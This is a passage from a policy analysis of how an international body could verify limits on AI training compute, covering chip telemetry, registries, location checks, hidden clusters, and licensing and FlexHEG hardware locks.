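"Several months" looks optimistic for anything beyond a prototype. In June 2026 the gateway of Cankaya and colleagues was still a design, and they expected a demonstration unit alone to take a small team of engineers a few months. Installing devices on every chip would then mean making millions of them. Each side would also want to scan the devices and take some apart to make sure they weren't being used to spy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't monitor well enough, and inspectors would keep checking that those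 chips stay off.

### What the readings would give away

A rival could learn very little from one hourly total. With a year of hourly totals for each chip, it could see when a laboratory started a large run, how big the run was, how often it crashed, and when the chips moved from training to serving users, perhaps weeks before a product launch.

The stakes are higher for governments. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, lists the dangers in the War on the Rocks essay on lessons from arms control. Monitoring could show how quickly a state can mobilise computation, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national-security work. Outages would show how reliable its computing base is. A foreign agency could combine the readings with satellite images, hiring records and power use, and keep them until better software could extract more.

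States have accepted some exposure of this kind before. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They consider lists of who owns which chips less sensitive than records of how the chips are used, which in their scheme would include model weights and training code.

Aguirre's office would need much less information if it only enforced a limit on the operations in each declared run. But Aguirre's rule also counts the earlier computation behind fine-tuned and distilled models. To count that, the office would have to examine company records that are far more valuable than a count of operations, which would make the secrecy problem worse.

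### Ways to reveal less

The simplest remedy is to send less detail. A machine at each site could add up the chips' readings and forward only a daily total for each declared run. This would hide individual chips' readings from rivals, but also from the office, which would need them to find training hidden among inference. The office would also have to trust the machine that adds up the readings. Daley notes that a series of totals may still show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

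Another option is to send readings after a delay, which Harack and colleagues treat as one of the terms states would have to negotiate. The example cluster completes about a tenth of a 10^27 FLOP run in 30 days, so a month's delay would leave plenty of time to react. A cluster ten times as large would finish the whole run in 29 days, before the office had seen the first reading. A company could send a hash of each reading immediately and the reading itself a month later, which would stop it from rewriting the record in between, but the office would still learn of the larger cluster's run only after it had finished.

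Making the reporting software open source, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program already is, addresses the fear that it collects more than the agreement allows. Publishing the code doesn't make the readings less revealing, and the office still needs attestation to know that a company is running the published version. Publication also lets cheaters study the checks. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to publish some details and keep others secret.

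The most ambitious remedy is a data center that releases only a verdict. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. In the smaller "trusted clusters" that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, while the inspected side controls the rooms around them, blocks radio signals and checks what people carry out. The company brings in its data, and the computers run the tests and release as little as a yes or no. For a computation limit, they might test whether a run's readings still fit its declaration.

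The office would not be able to examine the readings itself. Someone would have to write the tests in advance, and a broken counter could produce the same "no" as a secret run. The inspectors could ask for more output to tell the two apart, but even a few kilobytes might contain a valuable algorithm.

Confidential computing could provide something similar on existing chips. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to run safety tests without exposing the model or the tests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the technology would keep secrets from every state.

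Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the guarded building. They let a company prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the data behind it. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues compared published figures for a language model with 13 billion parameters and found that proving its output took about 500,000 times as much computation as producing it. The extra computation needed has been falling, but it would have to fall very much further for these proofs to be practical.

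### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's central claim is that these problems make one another worse. As a result, a technically better monitor can make agreement harder. A state that fears for its secrets restricts what it sends, so its rival is less sure that the state is complying. Better analysis of the remaining data restores some confidence but also uncovers more secrets, which makes the first state more cautious. Meanwhile, opponents of the deal in the rival state point to any remaining doubt and demand more access.

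The historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Seismology couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

This argument is convincing for raw telemetry, because the office and a foreign intelligence service would be reading the same numbers. It is weaker for a data center that releases only verdicts. If the data center gives one yes-or-no answer a month, the inspectors learn at most 12 bits a year, however good the tests inside become, provided that nothing else leaks out. Better software doesn't make the gateway's hashes more revealing either, though the number of hashes could show how busy a site was unless the gateway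 sent them at a fixed rate.

The problem returns when a result is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues list ways for an inspecting body to respond, starting with a request for clarification. It could then investigate particular sites more closely and request more output from the tests, and as a last step its inspectors might read the company's code directly. Each step exposes more information, and governments would take these steps when trust was already low. The privacy-preserving designs would probably weaken Daley's loop during routine monitoring, but much less in a dispute.

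Daley doesn't expect to break the loop either. He asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what a monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on, but he treats it as conjecture that this is possible against a hostile state. We can also only guess how strong the loop would be in practice, since no state has yet monitored another's chips.

### Who sees the data in nuclear monitoring

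Two international organisations in Vienna already receive readings from instruments around the world, and they have nearly opposite rules on who may see them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) places its own cameras, seals and detectors in nuclear facilities. Under its Model Additional Protocol, the template for its more extensive inspection agreements, states let these devices send data automatically to the agency's headquarters or regional offices, with due care for commercially sensitive information. The standard safeguards agreement bars the agency from passing what it learns to other states, though specific information may go to the agency's governing board and to staff who need it for their work. Other governments therefore usually have to rely on the agency's conclusions.

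*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the agency's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent for monitoring chips. For power meters in data centers, Baker and colleagues prefer another of the agency's practices, in which inspectors read a device's logs on site while the owner watches. This avoids a live connection out of the building, but on-site visits would be too slow for an office that had to approve computation every few hours.

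The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive material. Their data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses them and lists the events it finds. Member states can obtain all the data, raw and processed. Under the treaty, the states, not the centre, judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The system already operates, although the treaty has never entered into force.

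The test-ban system can share its data openly with little risk, since seismic stations don't record industrial secrets. Chip readings are closer to the IAEA's camera footage, so the IAEA's confidentiality rules look like the better model for the office. Under those rules, other states couldn't check the raw data themselves, so they would need a great deal of trust in the office's staff.

Missile telemetry under the START I treaty is a closer parallel to machines that report on themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the telemetry their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any playback equipment and format information needed to interpret it. Unlike a test flight, which is short and which other states can track by radar, a data center runs all year and nobody outside can count its operations.

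An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban system. Daley thinks that is too long for AI and proposes short rounds of trials, starting with national or unofficial exercises. These would test what each monitoring system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

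## Checking the readings against registries

The office learns from a signed reading how much work one chip did in one hour. It needs two registries to find out whether the chip's owner had declared that work and whether other chips did work that nobody reported. The chip registry records which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. The run registry records the large training runs that companies have declared and how much computation each should take.

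The office needs the chip registry to notice a chip that never sent a reading. It could add up a company's work from the readings alone, but it needs the run registry to have something to compare the total with. The run registry changes much faster than the chip registry, because a chip may stay in the same rack for years while a cluster's scheduling software can switch it from one job to another in minutes.

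### The chip registry

Aguirre doesn't list the fields of a chip registry, so this is one plausible version. Each entry would hold the chip's serial number, type, public key and peak speed in each number format, followed by its current owner, operator, site and cluster. Five events would change an entry:

| Event | Who reports it | What changes | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip maker | New entry | The packaging plant and memory supplier, from their own counts |
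| Sale | Seller and buyer, separately | Owner | Each party's report is a check on the other's |
| Installation | Data-center operator | Site and cluster | The office, from the chip's first signed reading and a location check |
| Move or loan | Owner | Site, cluster or operator | The operators at both ends, and a new location check |
| Scrapping | Owner | Entry closed | An inspector who sees the chip destroyed |

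The office needs a second source for every event because someone could otherwise hide a chip by omitting a report or filing a false one.

Manufacture is the easiest event to check. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory note that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. If a chip designer registered 900,000 chips and the packaging plant had counted 950,000, the office could ask about the other 50,000 before most of them reached a customer. Some would be defective, and the plant should have records of those.

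Sales are harder to follow because chips pass through distributors, server builders and cloud companies in several countries. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At roughly $30,000 a chip, each billion dollars' worth is about 33,000 chips.

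False reports of scrapping get less attention than smuggling but could matter as much. If an owner reports a working chip as scrapped, the office stops looking for it. The research group Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. If owners falsely reported 1 percent of them as scrapped, about 200,000 chips would drop out of the registry, enough for two clusters like the 100,000-chip example.

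### The run registry

A company would open an entry in the run registry before it starts training. The entry would list the clusters the company plans to use, the dates, the number format and the expected computation in FLOP. The company would also name any existing model it starts from, any teacher model and any AI system that generated the training data, so that the office can count earlier computation.

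The office would update the metered total in the entry as readings come in. If the run needs more computation than the company declared, the company would have to amend the entry before the run exceeds the declared amount. When the run ends, the company would record the resulting model, so that later entries for fine-tuned or distilled versions can refer back to it.

The 2025 edition of Aguirre's plan requires companies to register only runs above 10^25 FLOP. Smaller runs, experiments and all computation used to serve customers would appear in the chips' readings but not in the run registry. At a busy company, these could make up most of the computation. The readings can be checked against the registry only if companies also declare the rest of their computation, at least as a few totals by category.

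### Where the chips are

Location is the field that owners have most reason to falsify, since a chip sends the same readings wherever someone plugs it in. In the most discussed method of checking it, a trusted server contacts the chip, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server, provided that nobody has extracted the chip's private key. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delays.

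Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses this principle. Before its release, an Nvidia official said its accuracy was similar to that of other internet-based location services, as The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported. That is probably accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in, but it won't distinguish one building from the next. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that export-control officials would have fewer chips to investigate because they could set aside those that are very likely where they should be.

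The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed in July, also accepted periodic inspections of the buyer's site or certificates from American companies that keep continuous control of their chips.

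The bill would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3 the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final package, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks whom Eastland cites. Congress still has to vote on the package, though it has passed an annual defense bill every year for half a century.

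Chip companies have mainly objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

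Nvidia's policy has since moved toward Foster's position. On November 30 it announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers just over 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide count.

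If the act passes, it will supply part of a chip registry, but only to the American government. It covers exports, so it would leave out chips installed in the United States and Chinese companies' own chips. It also deals with a chip's location but not how much work the chip does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch. An international office would still need member states to hand over their records, and it would need a way to check them.

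### The comparison, step by step

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, all listed in the chip registry, and the office reviews one year of their computation. The declared figures are invented, but the others are calculated from the example cluster's speed.

| Quantity | FLOP in the year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Possible work | 3.2 × 10^27 | Chip registry: number of chips × peak speed × time |
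| Metered work | 1.26 × 10^27 | The chips' signed readings |
| Declared work | 1.20 × 10^27 | Run registry: one training run of 8 × 10^26, plus 4 × 10^26 for everything else |
| Unexplained remainder | 6 × 10^25 | Metered work minus declared work |

The office starts with the possible work because accurate readings cannot exceed it. If the metered total is higher, the registry contains a mistake or someone has forged readings.

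The metered work is only 40 percent of the ceiling, and a gap that large makes the ceiling a poor test. Comparing hours is a better one. The registered chips account for about 877 million chip-hours in the year, and the office can check that it has a reading for every hour, including those when a chip was idle. If readings were missing for 2 percent of the hours, the chips could have done 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at their usual speed, more than twice the 10^25 at which companies have to register a run.

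The office then subtracts the declared work from the metered work. The remainder of 6 × 10^25 operations is about 5 percent of the metered total and six times the registration threshold. It could come from a secret training run, a fault in the counters, or an honest difference in how the company and the hardware count. Counting differences can be very large. If the company's 8 × 10^26 left out repeated forward passes, the chips would have performed about 1.07 × 10^27 operations for that run alone, a difference of more than four times the remainder.

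An inquiry would therefore start with which chips and hours the surplus comes from. A surplus of about 5 percent on nearly every chip in nearly every hour looks like a counting problem. The same 6 × 10^25 operations could also be a year's work for 5,000 of the chips, or about 18 days' work for the whole cluster, and a surplus concentrated like that looks much more like an undeclared job. The office would ask the company what the chips were doing at the time, and compare the answer with the custodian's copy of the readings, the power records and the company's own logs. If none of this explains the surplus, inspectors could visit the site. The office might eventually refuse further computation, but how much evidence it should need for that is a separate question.

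### Random and systematic errors

Whether a 5 percent discrepancy is alarming depends on the kind of error that the counters make. Suppose first that each chip's count is typically off by 5 percent, but at random, so that some read high and others low. The errors then mostly cancel when the office adds them up. For independent errors, the typical error of the total in percent is the error of a single chip divided by the square root of the number of chips:

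error of total = 5% ÷ √100,000 ≈ 0.016%

This comes to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, a fiftieth of the registration threshold. The office could ignore it.

Suppose instead that every counter reads 5 percent low because they all run the same faulty firmware. The errors don't cancel, so the total is also 5 percent low, and the shortfall grows with more chips or more time. For the example fleet, the shortfall is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, so the counters could miss an entire run well above the registration threshold.

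Systematic errors are also the more likely kind here, since chips of one type share a design, a data sheet and usually firmware. The 15 percent overestimate in the A100 test from Nvidia's manual may be one. The office could reduce such errors by running a job of known size on a sample of chips and correcting the readings for any difference. It would have to repeat this for each chip type, number format and firmware version, and perhaps for different kinds of work.

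The remaining error matters more when the fleet is larger or the limit is lower. A company that could hide 5 percent of the example fleet's work would need about 16 years to reach Aguirre's 2025 limit of 10^27 FLOP with hidden work. At the same rate, a company with two million such chips could hide the work of 100,000 of them, or 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP a year, which is over the limit. A tolerance set as a percentage would therefore be far too generous to the largest companies. The office would do better to set it in FLOP for each company, well below the size of run it most wants to catch.

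### Company workload logs

The company's own records can show which of its jobs produced the remainder, which the readings can't. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes how such records might work. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to shift computation from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and safety research. For outsiders to believe that a company has done this, the company would have to publish how it divides its computation and let an auditor check.

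First, the company logs every job on its chips. The log records the type of job, who ran it, when, the type of chip, and the number of GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). For research jobs, it also identifies the code, the data and any further jobs that the first one started. For inference, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the output goes back into training. An office applying Aguirre's rule would need that last item to find out about distillation and synthetic data.

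The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much of its computation was idle. In one hypothetical example, 64 percent of the computation goes to capabilities research, 19 percent goes to serving customers, and 7 percent is idle.

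The company might publish these figures every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that aren't classed as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the computation they used. A project that used a tenth of the computation in that category would have about a 96 percent chance of being drawn at least once, while one that used a hundredth would have about a 26 percent chance. The sample would therefore mainly catch large projects that are falsely labeled.

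Dean and Larsen argue that this baseline method would not be robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to get around it. They worry especially that companies may use computation outside their own count or classify capabilities research as something else. Part of their concern is that both can happen without anyone deciding to lie.

Larsen and Dean estimate that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computation, it would be about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP a year for the example fleet, or more than seven runs at the registration threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Readings that accurate would be good enough to tell whether a company had cut its capabilities research from 64 percent of its computation to 20 percent, but much too coarse to catch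 a single run at the threshold. The estimate is also an untested judgment, since nobody has yet run the scheme. Larsen and Dean write in their blog copy of the proposal (2026) that they aren't very confident in any given detail.

Logs would be most useful alongside chip readings, because they come from a different source. A log records which job had which chips and for how long, while a reading measures how hard each chip worked. To hide a job, a company would have to falsify both consistently. If the 7 percent of the example fleet that the company calls idle were running at the usual speed, it would do 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP a year. An auditor with only the log would have to rely on the company's claim that those chips were idle, but the readings would show that they were busy.

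The log, the registry and the readings might all agree on a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP even though the company trained a different model from the one it declared. For this reason, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP are not enough to catch covert development, and that inspectors need tamper-proof evidence about each job. The hashes from Cankaya and colleagues' gateway could provide some of that evidence. This problem is less serious for a limit only on the amount of computation, because a run of the declared size uses the same allowance whatever model it trains. But it becomes serious again when one model builds on another, because a false entry about the starting model would remove that model's earlier computation from the count.

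### Chips missing from the registry

All of this concerns chips that the office already knows about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides an auditor's work into checking that the visible computation matches the company's account and checking that no other computation is hidden. Lifland argues that nearly every scheme for slowing AI development depends on both, because a company can use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule.

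Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement in a similar way, into three sub-problems:

- preventing escape, which means making sure that monitored chips don't break the rules
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means getting every new chip into a monitored site
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding the existing chips that nobody has declared

They then sorted the measures in eight proposals for agreements or verification under these headings. Seven of the eight, including Aguirre's, have a chip location registry, but Aguirre's is one of only two with no measure for finding hidden capacity. This is a gap in the plan, because the office could compare its figures perfectly and still miss a cluster that was never registered.

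Public records give a partial idea of how big the gap might be. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is also a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

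Sites are much harder to identify than owners. Epoch AI has located only about 15 percent of the chips. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the project looked only for very large data centers and used only public sources. Companies know where their own chips are, and an agreement would require them to declare those locations when it came into force, so the concern is chips whose owners would not declare them.

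Satellites can find large undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 H100s. A data center that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found at hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

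The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data center in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, particularly if they combine images with electricity records and informants. But the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

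Aguirre's 2025 threshold for clusters that need regular permission is 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably find. There are between about 1,300 and 30,000 known data centers of at least that size worldwide, so inspectors couldn't visit them all to look for undeclared chips. The office would have to rely on owners to register clusters with between 1,000 and 10,000 chips.

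Whether this is dangerous depends on how long a hidden cluster would need. At 40 percent of peak speed, the times are:

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

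At a limit of 10^27, the clusters that satellites are likely to miss are too slow to matter much. A hidden cluster would need about 100,000 chips to break the limit within a year, and a site of that size is hard to conceal. If the limit fell to 10^26, as it might when algorithms improve, 10,000 chips would be enough. At 10^25, only 1,000 would be needed, and finding them would be nearly hopeless. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that, as the threshold falls, detecting hidden capacity is the first of their three sub-problems to become intractable. They add that better methods for training over slow connections would let a developer spread the same work over several smaller sites.

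Tracking new chips from the factory would keep the hidden stock from growing. The office would then need to search mainly for chips sold before the agreement began, which would wear out and fall further behind newer models each year. The start date of registration matters because every year of sales without a registry adds chips that the office would later have to find. Chips in states outside the agreement would stay out of its reach whenever registration began.

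## Chips that need a license to keep running

The office can find a surplus in a company's readings only after the chips have done the work. Aguirre's 2024 scheme would let the office act earlier, because a chip would need a license for each new block of work and would halt without one. Researchers call this offline licensing, since the chip checks the license itself and needs no connection to the office while it runs. A remote stop command would be much less dependable because, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded, and kept off the internet.

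### Petrie's firmware design

James Petrie, who has worked at Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, had already published a simpler design that might run on existing chips. He wrote *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) with American export rules in mind but left open which regulator would sign the licenses, so an international office could sign them.

Each license is a small signed file containing the identity number of one chip, a license number and an allowance in clock cycles. The chip's firmware then works through these steps:

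1. At start-up, the chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware and that the version is no older than the minimum recorded in the chip. If either check fails, the chip doesn't start.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's memory for a license.
3. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
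4. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, asks for more licenses and does no computation until a valid one arrives.
5. If a license passes, the firmware records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
7. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. At an assumed speed of 1.7 billion cycles per second, the license lasts about 6.8 days. If every chip in the example cluster of 100,000 H100s used one such license at 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the amount at which companies must register a run, but only 2.4 percent of Aguirre's 2025 limit.

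Idle cycles count too, so this license limits running time more than work. At peak speed, the same licenses would allow 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and the design only has to switch chips on or off. An office enforcing a limit in FLOP could still use this design, but it would have to rely on the chips' readings to decide when to stop signing licenses.

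One drawback for honest owners is that a chip loses the rest of its current license when it loses power. A chip that restarts two days into a 6.8-day license gives up nearly five days of permission and has to use another license. Each used license also needs a permanent entry in memory that nobody can rewrite, and Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each license takes one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years at 6.8 days per license, even without restarts. Larger allowances would make the memory last longer, but the office's refusals would then take longer to take effect.

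### Stored licenses and live requests

In the main version of the 2024 design, an owner can load several licenses onto a chip in advance. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a fallback in which the chip generates a random number, the owner passes it to the regulator, and the regulator signs a license that works only with that number. The 2025 design makes this the main method. Its meter starts at zero every time the chip powers on, and it uses 128-bit random numbers, so a chip will practically never produce the same one twice.

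| | Licenses stored in advance | Licenses requested live |
|---|---|---|
| Site with no outside connection | Staff send in a list of chip numbers and bring back a batch of licenses | Staff carry random numbers out and licenses back at every renewal |
| Network outage | Chips work through their stored licenses | Chips run until the current allowance ends |
| Restart | The chip uses its next stored license | The chip needs a new license before it can work |
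| Stockpiling | Possible, up to the number of licenses issued | A license is useless for any later request |
| After the office stops signing | Chips keep running until the stock is gone | Chips keep running until the current allowance is gone |

Stockpiling is the main objection to stored licenses. If each chip in the example cluster had ten of them, the cluster could run for 68 days after the office stopped signing and perform 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about a quarter of the 2025 limit. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licenses, they ask for a signed statement from each chip that it has used its earlier ones. The office would also know how many licenses it had issued, so it could at least calculate the worst case.

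Live requests avoid the stockpile but make the cluster depend on the office's servers and the connection to them. Petrie's remedies are licenses that last for days, satellite links, and couriers carrying storage devices. Isolated sites have a further problem because the random numbers have to leave the building, and security staff can't tell by looking at one whether it is random or an encrypted secret. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes. If that is per chip, as the number of circuits in the design suggests, the example cluster would send out about a gigabyte at every renewal.

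With either method, a longer allowance protects the owner better against outages but slows the office's control. The office could set the length by deciding how much unauthorised work to tolerate. If it accepted an overshoot of 10^25 FLOP, or 1 percent of the 2025 limit, licenses for the example cluster could last 2.9 days. For a cluster ten times as large, they could last only about seven hours, which leaves little time to repair a broken connection. Live requests therefore seem better suited to the largest clusters, which could afford backup links, and stored licenses to small isolated sites that would need years to reach the limit.

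### What the license, meter and throttle must do

In a 2024 working paper for the think tank RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues divided any such scheme into a license, a meter and a throttling action, which is what the chip does when its permission runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adopts this division and discusses the security each part needs.

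The license must be impossible to forge, usable only once and valid for only one chip. Preventing forgery requires the chip to keep the regulator's public key in memory that its owner can't alter, and the regulator to keep the matching private key secret. Preventing reuse requires either a lasting record of used licenses or a fresh random number for each request. Tying the license to one chip requires the chip to have an identity number that nobody can change. The regulator could also divide the power to sign licenses among several key holders.

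The meter must count all the work that the license is meant to limit, and the owner must not be able to reset it or slow it down. Kulp and colleagues suggest several things it could count, including clock cycles, energy, uses of the arithmetic units, data moved to memory and data exchanged with other chips. Enforcing Aguirre's limit would require counting uses of the arithmetic units. Data exchanged between chips is a better sign of training spread over a large cluster, but it isn't a count of operations. Readings from several meters could be compared, and Petrie notes that a mismatch would need a consequence, such as cancelling the rest of the license.

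Throttling must take effect whenever the chip lacks a valid license, and it must cover every way the chip could do the restricted work. It needn't stop the chip completely. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, the example cluster would take 79 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but its owner could still save files and diagnose faults. This seems better than a full halt, at least for clusters of this size.

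The throttle must also not trigger by mistake, which is hard to ensure at scale. With licenses of 6.8 days, the example cluster would need about 5.4 million renewals a year. If one renewal in a million failed, about five chips a year would stop without cause, or about 37 with daily licenses. One stopped chip can hold up a whole training run, because the chips work in step. Renewing early would leave time for a second attempt. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips among the problems that still need research.

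### A lock spread across the chip

Petrie's firmware design relies on protections that manufacturers built for other purposes, and Petrie doesn't consider them fully secure against someone who physically possesses the chip. The 2025 design would instead build the lock into the circuits of new chips. Each of thousands of small "security blocks" would generate its own random number, check its own license and control a simple but essential function, such as routing data. If a block's allowance reached zero, that function would stop and the chip's calculations would be incorrect.

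Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks hold the regulator's public key in fixed wiring and contain no secret that an owner could extract. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, which is a sensible target for the office because unlocking a handful of chips wouldn't threaten the limit.

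Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight once designers add the protections that are normal in payment cards. If every copy of the signing key were destroyed, the chips would stay off permanently, so the regulator would need well-guarded backups in several places. Because a fault in the blocks could shut down legitimate work, manufacturers would have to test them as thoroughly as any other part of the chip. Petrie's paper presents a design, and nobody has reported making a chip with these blocks.

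### Rules that the hardware checks

A license limits how much work a chip may do, but not what kind of work. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let the hardware itself examine the work. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, came up with the concept, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

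In a FlexHEG device, the AI chip and its memory share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Data and instructions going to and from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can read them, sign statements about them and block operations. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys inside. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

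The guarantee processors would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it, to enforce a limit on training. If three groups of chips contributed 3 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to one set of model weights, the receipt for the weights would show 1.2 × 10^26. The company could choose to reveal only that the total was below 10^27, and the guarantee processors would block any operation that pushed the total above that limit. A fine-tuned model's count would include the count of the model it started from. Ordinary chip readings can't provide this combined total.

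The receipts have gaps where data enter or leave the system. Text written by a teacher model on other hardware would look like ordinary training data. Petrie and colleagues consider this problem open but probably solvable. They are less optimistic about systems assembled from several models, because each model could stay under the limit and no chip could detect that it was running only one part of a larger system. As a remedy, they suggest that developers report basic facts about their runs to a regulator, which brings back something like the run registry.

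The larger difference is that governments would agree on FlexHEG rules in advance, and those rules would apply to every device in the same way. With a license, an authority decides later and can consider facts no chip can observe, such as a failed audit, but it can also single out a company or a country. A FlexHEG device could combine the two by requiring a license only for very large runs and applying its rules to everything else.

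Petrie and colleagues also suggest a "baseline ruleset" for devices whose license or rules have expired. It might allow any work on a small cluster, or specific approved jobs such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. A refusal from the office would then stop a large training run without shutting down every service on the same type of chip. This would remove much of the fear of a remote off-switch. But regulators couldn't reliably force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it would be very hard to close.

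The rules could be updated with approval from anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, depending on how the device is set up. To make sure that owners install new rules, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received an update every three months or so. The update would then be a kind of license, because withholding it would eventually stop the chip. That could take up to about three months, in which time the example cluster performs about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

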